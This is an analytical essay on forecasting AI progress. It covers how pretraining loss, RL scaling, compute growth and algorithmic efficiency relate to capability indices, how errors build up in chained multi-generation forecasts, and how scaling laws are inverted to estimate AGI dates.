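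OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have roughly the same pretraining loss, as Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, but o3 scores 22 points higher on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The last column gives scores from Epoch AI's own index, in an edition from around the end of 2025, with the uncertainty range for each.

| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Anthropic's version of the index | Epoch AI's index |
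|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 | 128.3 (118–131) |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 (131–139) |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 (144–149) |

Scores shift by a point or two between versions, but the ranges for GPT-4o and o3 are far apart. Someone who had correctly forecast o3's loss and estimated its ability from existing models with that loss would have expected it to be about as capable as GPT-4o. That ability estimate would have been off by 22 points, more than twice what GPT-4.5 gained over GPT-4o from a much larger pretraining run.

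RL compute accounts for only part of the 22 points, because o3, as a reasoning model, also uses far more compute per question. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) has the same difficulty separating these effects for reasoning models in general, because companies scaled up RL, reasoning tokens and the compute used for answering within the same few months.

In that report, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability and checked how well each predicted later models. On three of the four measures, one straight line for ordinary models and another for reasoning models worked best. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, WeirdML, is a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which a model gets only five attempts and no outside tools. It showed no sign of acceleration, though Epoch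 AI had only about a year of earlier data for it. The three measures that sped up lean heavily on programming and mathematics, where RL is easiest to apply because a computer can check the answer. These data don't support extending the faster trend to, say, legal work.

### Scaling laws for RL

To forecast the RL stage from pilot runs, as it does for pretraining, a company first needs a suitable measure to plot. Pretraining loss falls smoothly, but RL rewards often stay near zero and then climb quickly. In 2023 Jacob Hilton, Jie Tang and John Schulman addressed this problem for game-playing programs by replacing the score with the smallest amount of compute needed to reach it. This measure followed a power law in model size and in the amount of play.

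For language models, the most thorough public attempt so far is *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), by Devvrit Khatri, Lovish Madaan and colleagues, who used more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the pass rate R on held-out problems:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R₀ is the pass rate before RL, A is the ceiling it approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the pass rate rises. Suppose R₀ is 20%, A is 60%, B is 1 and C_mid is 10,000 GPU-hours. The pass rate is 24% after 1,000 GPU-hours, 40% after 10,000, 56% after 100,000 and just under 60% after a million, so the last tenfold increase in compute adds only about three points.

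Khatri and colleagues found that many popular choices, such as the order in which the model sees problems, mostly change how fast it approaches the ceiling, while others change the ceiling itself. They used the curve to make a good prediction of the result of a 100,000 GPU-hour run from its first half.

That is progress, but the forecast only extended one run by a factor of two, with the model and the problems held fixed, while OpenAI's GPT-4 forecast went from small models to one with 10,000 times the compute. Like the floor in pretraining, the ceiling A is hard to estimate from a run that hasn't begun to level off. The ceiling also changes with a new base model or a new set of training problems, and companies change both often.

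The one public hint of how RL scales across models comes from comparing o1 and o3. OpenAI said in 2025 that o3 had taken about ten times as much training compute as o1, probably referring mainly to the RL stage. On Anthropic's version of the index, o1 scores 142.5 and o3 scores 149. Two models are too few to establish a trend, particularly since other things changed between them as well.

The amount of compute RL now uses also makes the recent trend a poor guide to future progress. When post-training took a hundredth of the compute of pretraining, a company could make it a hundred times larger while only doubling total compute. A second hundredfold increase would take roughly fifty times as much total compute, so RL can then grow only as fast as the company's supply of chips. Some of the faster progress of reasoning models probably came from this one-time increase, and a forecaster who extends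 the trend by several years is assuming that it will happen again.

### What a forecast made in January 2026 would have missed

OpenAI's loss record allows a test of this on a real company. Cotra and Denain analysed it for METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do. They plotted the losses against release dates and fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, leaving OpenAI's unreleased internal model out of the fit. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

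The factor of seven is approximate. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's own range is four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend. The fast line is also based on a few models from a period of less than a year.

In January 2026, the loss of OpenAI's standard models was about 0.90. Extending the trend up to that point would have given a forecast of 0.88 for the end of November, whereas METR's fast line gives about 0.78. This error of 0.10, which built up in less than a year, is nearly twice the error that the wrong floor caused two generations out in the worked example.

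At a decline of 0.022 a year, the forecaster would have expected OpenAI to reach 0.78 in 2031. On OpenAI's map of abilities, 0.88 is about the level of GPT-4.5, and new abilities in mathematics and security appear below 0.80. The forecaster would therefore have expected those abilities at least four years too late.

This was a failure of trend extrapolation, though, and not necessarily of scaling laws. A scaling law predicts loss from compute and a recipe, not from the date. OpenAI's staff knew in January what they were about to train and on how much compute, so they may have had an accurate forecast for the next model, while outsiders had only the dates to extrapolate from. Raschka would have liked to see the same losses plotted against training FLOP. Without that plot, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the drop came from compute and how much from a better recipe.

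### Why the loss fell faster

The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks the breakpoint in METR's chart has a mostly mundane explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, which gw describes as common knowledge in the field. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from around March 2026, almost the same time as the breakpoint. gw guesses that GPT-6.2 followed five or six months later, which fits outside estimates that a very large run takes three or four months. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of accumulated improvements, and then used the computing capacity it had built in the meantime. gw calls this the "null hypothesis to beat" and criticises METR for leaving it out.

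Mowshowitz thinks that, apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, and that pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

GPT-4.5 is usually assumed to have used ten times GPT-4's compute. If it did, the increase lowered the loss from about 0.91 to 0.876, or by 0.034. At that rate, a further fall of 0.12 would take roughly 3,400 times the compute, even ignoring diminishing returns. No company scaled up that much in a year, so if these losses are comparable, compute alone can't explain a fall that large.

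Losses per token aren't comparable across generations if the record ignores OpenAI's switch to a new tokenizer with GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens, an equally good model has about 5% higher average loss per token. GPT-4's loss of 0.91 would then be 0.96 in the new units, and the fall from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 would be 0.08 instead of 0.034. At that rate, a fall of 0.12 would take only about 30 times the compute, less than a hundredth of the estimate without the correction. The 5% is hypothetical, but it is a small change for a tokenizer.

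Fivefold annual growth in compute, left unused for two years, gives a factor of 25. Two years of better recipes give a factor of about 3.5 at the pace Patel and Han measured on small public models, or 100 at the rumoured pace of tenfold a year. Multiplied together, these are equivalent to 90 to 2,500 times the compute. The amount needed is somewhere between 30 and 3,400 times. These ranges are wide, but they overlap, so delayed research plus more compute could explain the whole drop without any change in the pace of research.

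If so, the fast pace shouldn't last, because a company can use up a backlog only once. The loss would then return to roughly its old pace, or to Anthropic's.

METR's chart is more alarming if AI is doing the work. AI systems already write much of the code at these companies, and they could help a lot with data. Patel and Han cite AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's point that many past improvements in training data look like things an automated researcher could find by training on different mixtures and checking the results. If AI can do this, the loss might fall faster still. Pachocki thinks AI could bring a surge of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

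AI is harder to credit with the break in early 2026, because the research behind a model that appeared around March 2026 was mostly done in 2024 and 2025, with much weaker assistants. Pachocki's own date for the avalanche is also still in the future. AI probably contributed something, especially to the later models, but nobody has published data that would show how much, such as the number of experiments behind each improvement.

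Finally, the acceleration may be partly an artefact of the measurement. If the change of tokenizer means that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 belong about 0.05 higher on the chart, the early slope was about 0.04 a year instead of 0.022, and the later slope is about four times as steep instead of seven. This correction would not change the drop within 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer again.

Toby Ord worries that newer models simply train on more code, which would affect the 2026 results. This is plausible, since Raschka lists the share of code in the data mix among the things companies tune in pretraining. Mowshowitz doubts that it explains the shape of the graph. OpenAI could easily test this by scoring the same models on recent prose.

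### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic's record helps to choose between these explanations, because an acceleration in research methods should appear at every lab, while a backlog at OpenAI should affect only OpenAI. Kaplan published Anthropic's losses on 4 December 2026. According to 机器之心's figures, they fell by a fifth in a little over three years, from the first Claude to Claude Fable 5. OpenAI's loss hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

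Only the shapes of the OpenAI and Anthropic loss curves are comparable. According to Techkoll, METR's updated analysis found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR thinks the difference is partly due to OpenAI's curve being fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling.

Anthropic's curve favours gw's account. Anthropic didn't stall in the same way as OpenAI, and its curve bends much less. If AI assistance had been the main cause of OpenAI's sharp break, Anthropic would probably show one too, since its staff have had access to coding models at least as good. The milder bend could still reflect some general speed-up, from AI or from more compute. It is also weak evidence that OpenAI's break isn't purely an artefact, since Anthropic may have changed its own data mix.

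### Loss and abilities broke at different times

Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor the METR Capability Index has a break in early 2026. If the faster fall in loss reflected a general jump in intelligence, one would expect these ability scores to jump with it.

Earlier, the reverse happened. The best score on Epoch AI's index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models and in the middle of the period when OpenAI's loss was flat. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist breaks this down by company. The rate of improvement in OpenAI's scores roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, and the best overall score tracked whichever company was ahead.

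People have attributed Anthropic's break in trend to coding agents that help with research. nostalgebraist asks why the cause shouldn't be large-scale RL, as it was at OpenAI a year earlier. Nobody attributed OpenAI's 2024 break to research agents, which weren't good enough then. Large-scale RL seems to me the right default explanation, although two similar bends in noisy data could have different causes.

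On 5 December, three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, suggested why the loss could break from its trend while the indices don't. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token. On the indices, a model can write any number of tokens before answering, so its score also depends on how well it uses long outputs, which can improve while the loss stays the same. OpenAI's models may have gained mostly from that skill in 2024 and 2025 and mostly from better prediction in 2026, and the total could still have risen at a steady rate. This is only a hypothesis, and METR published it as a research note, which gets less review than its reports.

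Anyone forecasting the abilities of OpenAI's models from their loss faces the same practical difficulty whether or not the hypothesis is correct. In the years up to 2025, scores rose by 20 points or more while loss barely changed. In 2026, a large fall in loss came with no extra rise in scores. A conversion from loss to scores fitted to either period would fail badly on the other, and a forecaster in 2024 had no pilot run that could have revealed the coming switch.

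## Chaining forecasts over several generations

A company that forecasts one model at a time can correct its forecasts after each training run. Its staff refit the scaling law, test the model and update their estimates of which abilities come with which loss. A forecast two or three generations ahead gets none of these corrections, because the models in between don't exist yet. The forecaster has to predict the next model, then use that prediction in place of real results to predict the one after.

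### Building the chain

Each link starts with planned compute. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model*, a calculator for forecasting transformative AI, estimates this from projected training investment and compute per dollar. The forecaster multiplies planned compute by the efficiency gain expected from better recipes to get effective compute, the amount the old recipe would need to match the new one. The fitted law converts effective compute into a loss, and a map such as Pachocki's converts the loss into abilities. The next link repeats these steps, starting from the predicted model.

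This example uses the earlier law, L = 0.6 + 0.4·C^(−0.1), where C is compute relative to the next planned model. Suppose a generation takes three years and efficiency triples every year. Each link in the chain multiplies compute by 100 and efficiency by 27, so effective compute grows 2,700-fold per generation. The last column shows what OpenAI's map would give if these invented losses were on OpenAI's scale.

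| Model | Effective compute | Forecast loss | Entry on OpenAI's map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next model | 1 | 1.000 | roughly GPT-3.5 |
| One generation later | 2,700 | 0.782 | new abilities in mathematics and security |
| Two generations later | 7.3 million | 0.682 | further transformative abilities (expected) |
| Three generations later | 20 billion | 0.637 | none |

Chained forecasts can predict a model's loss further ahead than its capabilities. According to 机器之心, OpenAI's best internal model has a loss of 0.732, so nobody has seen what a model at 0.682 can do, and Pachocki offers no guess for 0.637.

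If the inputs stay the same in every link, chaining forecasts gives the same answer as one long extrapolation. Chaining only helps if the forecaster changes the inputs along the way, for example by assuming slower compute growth once funding becomes limited.

The efficiency gain is the least certain input. Ho and colleagues found that pretraining efficiency tripled each year between 2012 and 2023. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates about 3.5-fold a year, while Patel and Han's small public models improved a little less than twofold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates 16-fold to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025. That estimate includes post-training and tracks the model that reached each level of ability with the least training compute. It probably overstates how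 fast the leaders improve, because followers can copy methods that the leaders had to discover.

If the true rate is a doubling instead of a tripling, the chained forecast overstates effective compute by a factor of 3.4 after one generation, 11 after two and 38 after three. The loss two generations later would be 0.705 instead of 0.682, which puts it just outside the range where Pachocki expects the next set of abilities to appear.

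### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

Some errors affect only one link. A bug might slightly reduce one run's performance, or a team might find an unusually good data source for one model. These errors are independent, so a bad surprise in one generation can offset a good one in another. If each link's error is typically 1 unit, the total error after four links is typically √4, or 2 units.

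Other errors recur in every link, as when a forecaster uses the same wrong efficiency rate each time. These errors all have the same sign, so four errors of 1 unit each add up to 4 units. The wrong floor in the earlier example caused this kind of error, which grew from 2.5% to 16% over four generations.

A real chain has both kinds. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how they combine for a simple forecast of a trend. Let y be the logarithm of a technology's cost. In each period it changes by a steady amount μ, called the drift, plus a random surprise n with typical size K:

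y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

The forecaster doesn't know μ, so they average the last m changes and extend that average τ periods ahead. The forecast is wrong by

τ·(μ − μ̂) + the sum of the next τ surprises

where μ̂ is the estimated drift. The surprises are independent, so they contribute τK² to the expected squared error. The drift estimate is an average of m noisy changes, so its own squared error is K²/m. The forecaster uses that estimate in all τ periods, which multiplies its squared error by τ². Adding the two contributions and taking the square root gives a typical error of

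K·√(τ + τ²/m)

The table treats each generation as one period and sets K to 1.

| Generations ahead | Independent errors only | Shared error only | Trend from 5 past steps | Trend from 3 past steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 2.00 | 1.67 | 1.83 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 3.00 | 2.19 | 2.45 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 2.68 | 3.06 |

The only shared error in Farmer and Lafond's formula is the error in estimating the drift. When the drift is estimated from five past steps, this error makes up a sixth of the squared error one generation ahead and 44% four generations ahead. The last column may better match the situation of someone forecasting from whole-number GPT models, since GPT-1 to GPT-4 supply only three steps.

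These errors grow more slowly than progress. Suppose an ability index rises by an average of 20 points per generation, and each rise typically differs from that average by 5 points. A forecast based on five past steps would predict a gain of 20 points after one generation, with an error of about 5.5 points (27%), and a gain of 80 points after four, with an error of about 13 points (17%). Forecasters can therefore be fairly confident about whether AI will be much better in four generations, but whether it will pass a particular threshold becomes harder to predict with each generation ahead.

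Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by forecasting the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to beer, as of past dates. They made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each from only five yearly changes. The errors grew with distance much as the formula predicts, but they were larger. Five changes give a poor estimate of K, which doubles the expected squared error measured against that estimate. The actual squared errors were about twice that, because surprises tended to come in runs, with one good year making another more likely. Together these effects double the typical errors for five past steps in the table, to about 2.2, 3.3, 4.4 and 5.4.

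Farmer and Lafond's study is an optimistic guide for AI for two reasons. First, they started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not clearly improved over their whole record, including nuclear power, whose costs rose. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to drop. Second, the technologies that improved faster also improved less steadily. The cost of DNA sequencing, which improved fastest, fell by an average of 0.84 a year in natural logarithms, and the typical deviation from that trend in a single year was 0.83. Tripling efficiency every year is faster still, at 1.10. If AI followed the same pattern, efficiency in a typical year would be above or below the trend by a factor of about 2.4, though this estimate extends their fitted line beyond the data.

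Forecasting from compute instead of dates does not remove the shared error. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on calendar time with forecasts based on cumulative production, which reflects how much effort has gone into a technology. When one forecast was too optimistic, the other usually was too, by a similar amount, so two methods that agree may both be wrong.

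### How long a recipe lasts

The formula assumes that the trend continues, but a scaling law can stop applying when the company changes its recipe. Suppose there is a 70% chance in each generation that the fitted recipe still applies.

| Generations ahead | Chance that the recipe still applies |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 2 | 49% |
| 3 | 34% |
| 4 | 24% |

The 70% figure is invented, but it seems reasonable given that the main source of progress at OpenAI moved from pretraining to post-training and back within about three years.

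The table assumes the survival rate is known to be 70%. If the forecaster thinks it is equally likely to be 90% or 50%, the first row stays at 70% but the fourth rises to 36%, because a recipe that has survived three changes is probably one of the durable ones. Uncertainty about the survival rate therefore makes a long chain more likely to hold, but the forecaster still doesn't know which kind of recipe they have.

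### Why a chain can outlive its recipe

When a method stalls, a company moves its money and staff to whatever now works best, so the overall trend can continue even though each method runs out. People who make this argument often point to computer chips, where manufacturers kept Moore's law going for decades by repeatedly replacing the techniques behind it. Farmer and Lafond's data support the argument more broadly. Trends in their data sometimes broke, but the breaks weren't large or common enough to make forecasting useless.

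By 机器之心's figures, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a pretraining loss of 0.279, so a forecaster who tracked only loss would have seen no progress for eight months. But their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* notes that, ironically, Epoch AI's faster trend began when people were saying that pretraining had hit a wall.

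The best argument for long chains is that a new method can replace a recipe whose gains are slowing. It implies that forecasters should chain forecasts of overall ability instead of one recipe's loss. But the trend continues only if each replacement arrives in time, and forecasters can't name the next one in advance. Reasoning models did arrive in time, though some of their gain probably came from the one-time scale-up of reinforcement learning.

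The overall trend has also changed speed. Epoch AI's index sped up in April 2024, and extending its older trend for two years from then would have predicted only a little more than half of the actual gain. Epoch AI also notes that growth in METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete sped up by 40% in October 2024. Loss has also started falling faster, most visibly in the change of slope that METR found at OpenAI. At Anthropic, a straight line from the first Claude in March 2023 through Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 predicts a loss of 0.251 in September 2026. Fable 5.2, released that month, has a loss of 0.237, so the loss fell about one and a half times as far as the line predicted.

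The replacement of one method by another explains why a trend continues, but not why it should continue at the same rate. Under Farmer and Lafond's formula, most of the error in long-range forecasts comes from misestimating the drift, which is the trend's average rate of change, and AI's drift has changed at least once since 2023.

### Limits on compute

Training compute can't grow a hundredfold per generation for much longer. Suppose that a run costs $300 million today, that a generation takes three years and that a dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute each year. Each generation's run would then cost about 36 times as much as the last. The next would cost $11 billion, the second $400 billion and the third about $14.5 trillion, which is nearly half the yearly output of the United States. The first is plausible and the second might be, but the third isn't. Compute growth therefore has to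 slow within about two generations unless chips improve much faster or AI makes companies enormously richer.

Slower growth in compute would probably also slow the search for better recipes, because researchers need compute for experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* models this effect on the time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI can complete with a 50% success rate. In that model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. The paper found a roughly linear relationship between the logarithms of training compute and time horizon in Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models. It uses OpenAI's projections of its compute spending to forecast how much a slowdown would delay gains in time horizon.

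机器之心 reports a contrasting view from Kaplan, who thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run above 10²⁶ FLOP. The two views are more compatible than they look, because Kaplan also considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, since experiments, synthetic data and RL all use it. Even if a forecaster can ignore the size of the final run, ignoring the company's total compute could still make the forecast wrong.

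Companies may also slow down on purpose. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. Six weeks is about 4% of a three-year generation. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) argues that a longer pause would leave companies with unused improvements. If the pause ended, a company could apply them all at once and return close to its old trend. A pause could then make a forecast wrong for a few years and roughly right afterwards.

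### AI that speeds up its own research

If AI models do a growing share of AI research, each generation could speed up work on the next. A chain with a fixed efficiency gain leaves this out. The next table extends the worked chain under two scenarios. In the first, the pace of efficiency research doubles with every generation after the first link, so the 27-fold gain becomes 729-fold in the second link and about 530,000-fold in the third. In the second, the pace of research stays the same, but compute grows only tenfold per generation after the first link.

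| Model | Fixed pace | Research doubles in pace | Compute growth slows |
|---|---|---|---|
| One generation later | 0.782 | 0.782 | 0.782 |
| Two generations later | 0.682 | 0.659 | 0.704 |
| Three generations later | 0.637 | 0.610 | 0.659 |

With faster research, the loss reaches 0.659 one generation earlier than with slower compute growth. The three losses in the last row are close only because they are all near the floor of 0.6, and the effective compute behind them differs by a factor of up to 50 million.

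AI produced a wave of results in mathematics in 2026, and Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that a similar avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027. According to Lorica's summary, AI would contribute to those advances. Pachocki hedged the claim and gave no probability, but he sees OpenAI's unpublished research, so his remark is a good reason not to treat the recent pace as an upper limit.

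AI already does some of this work. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026) reports OpenAI figures showing that the share of two-to-four-hour tasks its agents complete unaided rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. OpenAI also says its coding system, Codex, contributed to insights about pretraining. According to Constantin's *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (2026), the company reported in September 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work.

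These figures measure activity, and research may speed up by much less. If half of a project's time goes to thinking and coding and the other half to waiting for experiments, the project would go only twice as fast even if AI did the thinking and coding instantly. Todd concluded earlier in 2026 that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration.

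METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest outside look at the question. METR estimated that the abilities of Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as the historical trend, as 虎嗅网 reports, but explanations other than AI-run research remain possible. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so readers can't check how METR weighed those explanations. Anthropic's later *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular public figures on how much of its research AI performs. A series of these figures would let outsiders use measurements in a chained forecast where they now have to guess.

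Larsen and colleagues think it is plausible that today's base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI researcher better than any human, which could then design smarter models. In that case, a forecaster who chains pretraining forecasts could predict every loss correctly and still miss the most important change, because the chain leaves out post-training.

A chained forecast that assumes fixed inputs would underestimate the pace of progress if AI ran the research, and overestimate it if compute were limited. The two errors could offset each other for a while, but there is no reason to expect them to be the same size.

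### Three long forecasts against the record

Several people published forecasts years ago that looked more than one model generation ahead, and much of what they predicted can be checked as of December 2026. The three discussed here are well known partly because AI did progress quickly, so they are probably better than a typical long-range forecast.

The oldest and most explicit chain is Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020). Finnveden used the eight model sizes in the GPT-3 paper to relate loss to accuracy on 11 groups of benchmarks. He then used Kaplan's 2020 scaling law to predict the loss of larger models and read the accuracy off his curves. Because he couldn't tell where the curves would bend, he fitted both straight lines and S-curves. He thought the straight lines would be too optimistic above about 90% and the S-curves more likely to be too pessimistic. He warned that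 such extrapolations become much less reliable the further they extend.

Finnveden thought it unlikely that models would beat many of these benchmarks within the next hundredfold increase in compute. GPT-4 used roughly 70 times GPT-3's compute, by Epoch AI's estimates. OpenAI's published scores for the two models, with a few worked examples in the prompt, overlap on four of the tests:

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | GPT-4 |
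|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending) | 79.3% | 95.3% |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 51.5% | 96.3% |
| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 77.7% | 87.5% |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 36.5 | 80.9 |

Models had nearly finished two of the four within one generation, so the forecast was slightly too slow. Part of the reason is that Chinchilla replaced Kaplan's way of dividing compute in 2022, so developers could reach a given loss with less compute than Finnveden assumed. His forecast about data held up better. He estimated that Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, held about a trillion tokens of text, and he thought developers could go at least ten times beyond that. Marin's 535B model trained on 18 trillion tokens. He was also right that a model could do very well on these benchmarks and still be much worse than people at many important tasks,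 as GPT-4 was.

Jacob Steinhardt's *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (2023) forecast AI models seven years ahead. He argued that people underestimate progress because they imagine today's models with a few improvements, when they should extend the historical rate of progress. He expected the models of 2030 to be superhuman at coding and hacking, and better than most professional mathematicians at proving well-posed theorems. In AI research, they would run experiments and write up the results while people chose the direction and judged the work.

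Steinhardt's forecast for mathematics came true more than three years early. In November 2026, mathematicians at Anthropic working with Claude published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about 17 million lines of computer-checked code. Steinhardt had also quoted a forecasting site's median date of 2028 for an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. The AI research he described also closely resembles that of late 2026. He had allowed for progress at its past rate, but progress then sped up.

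The date he forecast for a model that could work for several human days before needing a reset is now closer. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents were finishing just under half of their two-to-four-hour tasks unaided. His most cautious estimate, a 40% chance that a general-purpose model in 2030 could assemble a complicated scale-model car on its own, is still unresolved.

*Situational Awareness* (2024), by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, made the boldest of the three forecasts. He measured progress in effective compute, and expected larger training runs and better algorithms to each add about half an order of magnitude a year for the four years after GPT-4. He added further gains from turning chatbots into agents that could use tools and work for longer, and concluded that models could plausibly do the job of an AI researcher by 2027.

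His compute forecast was too high, at least for Anthropic. Growth of half an order of magnitude a year from GPT-4's release implies training runs about 75 times larger than GPT-4's by December 2026. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, under five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, yet the company stayed at the frontier. Better algorithms must have contributed much more than he allowed for.

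The abilities still arrived roughly on schedule. Chatbots became agents, and OpenAI's agents now do more days of work than its staff. It is unclear whether agents will be able to do a researcher's whole job by the end of 2027. The share of a set of short tasks they can finish doubled in seven months to half, but that is still far from running a project for months. His errors about compute and algorithms largely cancelled, which supports chaining forecasts of the total, but his separate figures would have been unreliable for planning a data centre.

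## Turning a chain of forecasts into a date for AGI

A scaling law predicts the loss that a model should reach with a planned amount of compute. To get a date for AGI, a forecaster has to use the law in reverse. They choose the loss or ability that counts as AGI, find the compute needed to reach it, and estimate the year a company will have that much. Small errors become very large when the forecaster calculates the compute.

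### Running the law backwards

Solving the scaling law for compute gives

C = (A / (L* − c))^(1/α)

where L* is the chosen loss. Because the exponent α is small, 1/α is large. If α is 0.1, the formula raises the bracket to the tenth power, so a 1% error in the target's height above the floor becomes a 10% error in compute. At Epoch AI's estimate of fivefold growth in compute a year, halving the excess loss means a wait of 4.3 years if α is 0.1 (1,024 times the compute) or 2.2 years if it is 0.2 (32 times).

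Algorithmic progress shortens the wait by reducing the compute needed for a given result. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of this reduction, ranging from 2.8-fold to fourfold a year. If it is threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year and the two waits fall to 2.6 and 1.3 years.

The choice of target loss affects the date more as the target approaches the curve's floor. On the invented curve L = 0.6 + 0.4·C^(−0.1), reaching a loss of 0.75 takes about 18,000 times the compute of the next model, 0.70 takes a million times and 0.65 takes a billion times. If compute grows 15-fold a year, these losses come 3.6, 5.1 and 7.7 years after the next model. A target of 0.58 gives no date because it is below the floor of 0.6.

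### From loss to a length of text

*Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) is the fullest attempt to work out which loss counts as human-level. Its method, the Direct Approach, uses an imagined judge who reads a text one token at a time and has to decide whether a person or a model wrote it. Barnett and Besiroglu argue that if a judge can't tell a model's research papers from a scientist's, the model must be able to do the work the papers describe.

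Suppose a person would use a certain word next with probability 2% and the model would use it with probability 1%. If the word appears, it doubles the odds that the writer is a person, which raises the log odds by ln 2, or 0.69. Other words lower the odds. Over a long human text, each token raises the log odds on average by the model's loss minus the entropy of human writing, the unpredictability that no model could remove. The Direct Approach assumes that this entropy equals the fitted loss floor, so the evidence per token equals the excess loss.

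A judge who wants odds of 10 to 1 needs the logarithm to reach ln 10, or 2.3. Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, gives a simple version of the resulting formula:

T ≈ s·ln 10 / (L − c)

T is the number of tokens the judge reads before deciding. The slowdown factor, s, accounts for people noticing only some of the evidence. An ideal judge has s = 1, and a judge with s = 10 needs ten times as much text.

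Barnett and Besiroglu call this length the model's k-performance. In their example, a grandmaster needs 250 moves to tell a chess program from a human grandmaster. Few games last that long, so the program probably plays about as well as a grandmaster.

Chinchilla's scaling law then links the length to compute. In Liu's form, the excess loss is 1070/C^0.154, where C is compute in FLOP, so a hundredfold increase in compute roughly doubles the length of text a model can write before the judge catches it. For GPT-4, at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the excess loss is about 0.14. An ideal judge would catch it after about 17 tokens, and a judge with a slowdown of 10 after about 170. A 4,000-word scientific paper is 27 times as long as those 170 tokens, and Liu calculates that a model would need about two billion times GPT-4's compute to write one without being caught.

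### Why the answer is an upper bound

Barnett and Besiroglu treat the result as an upper bound on the compute needed for AGI, because a model can be competent without passing for human. A Go program, for example, can beat every professional and still play moves that no person would. Companies may also find a way to reach human-level ability that takes less compute than imitating people ever more closely. If the scaling law holds, the calculated compute should therefore be enough, but AGI could arrive with much less.

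The bound is also very uncertain. Barnett and Besiroglu asked Epoch's staff to guess its two unknown inputs, the slowdown and the length of text that a transformative model has to sustain. The 15th and 85th percentiles were about 10 and 290 for the slowdown, and about 3,100 and 142,000 tokens for the length. The middle values are about 53 and 21,000 tokens, respectively. For these guesses, Liu's formula gives the following amounts of compute, in FLOP.

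| Length of text needed | Slowdown of 10 | Slowdown of 53 | Slowdown of 290 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,100 tokens | 3 × 10³³ | 6 × 10²⁸ | 10²⁴ |
| 21,000 tokens | 8 × 10³⁸ | 2 × 10³⁴ | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| 142,000 tokens | 2 × 10⁴⁴ | 4 × 10³⁹ | 6 × 10³⁴ |

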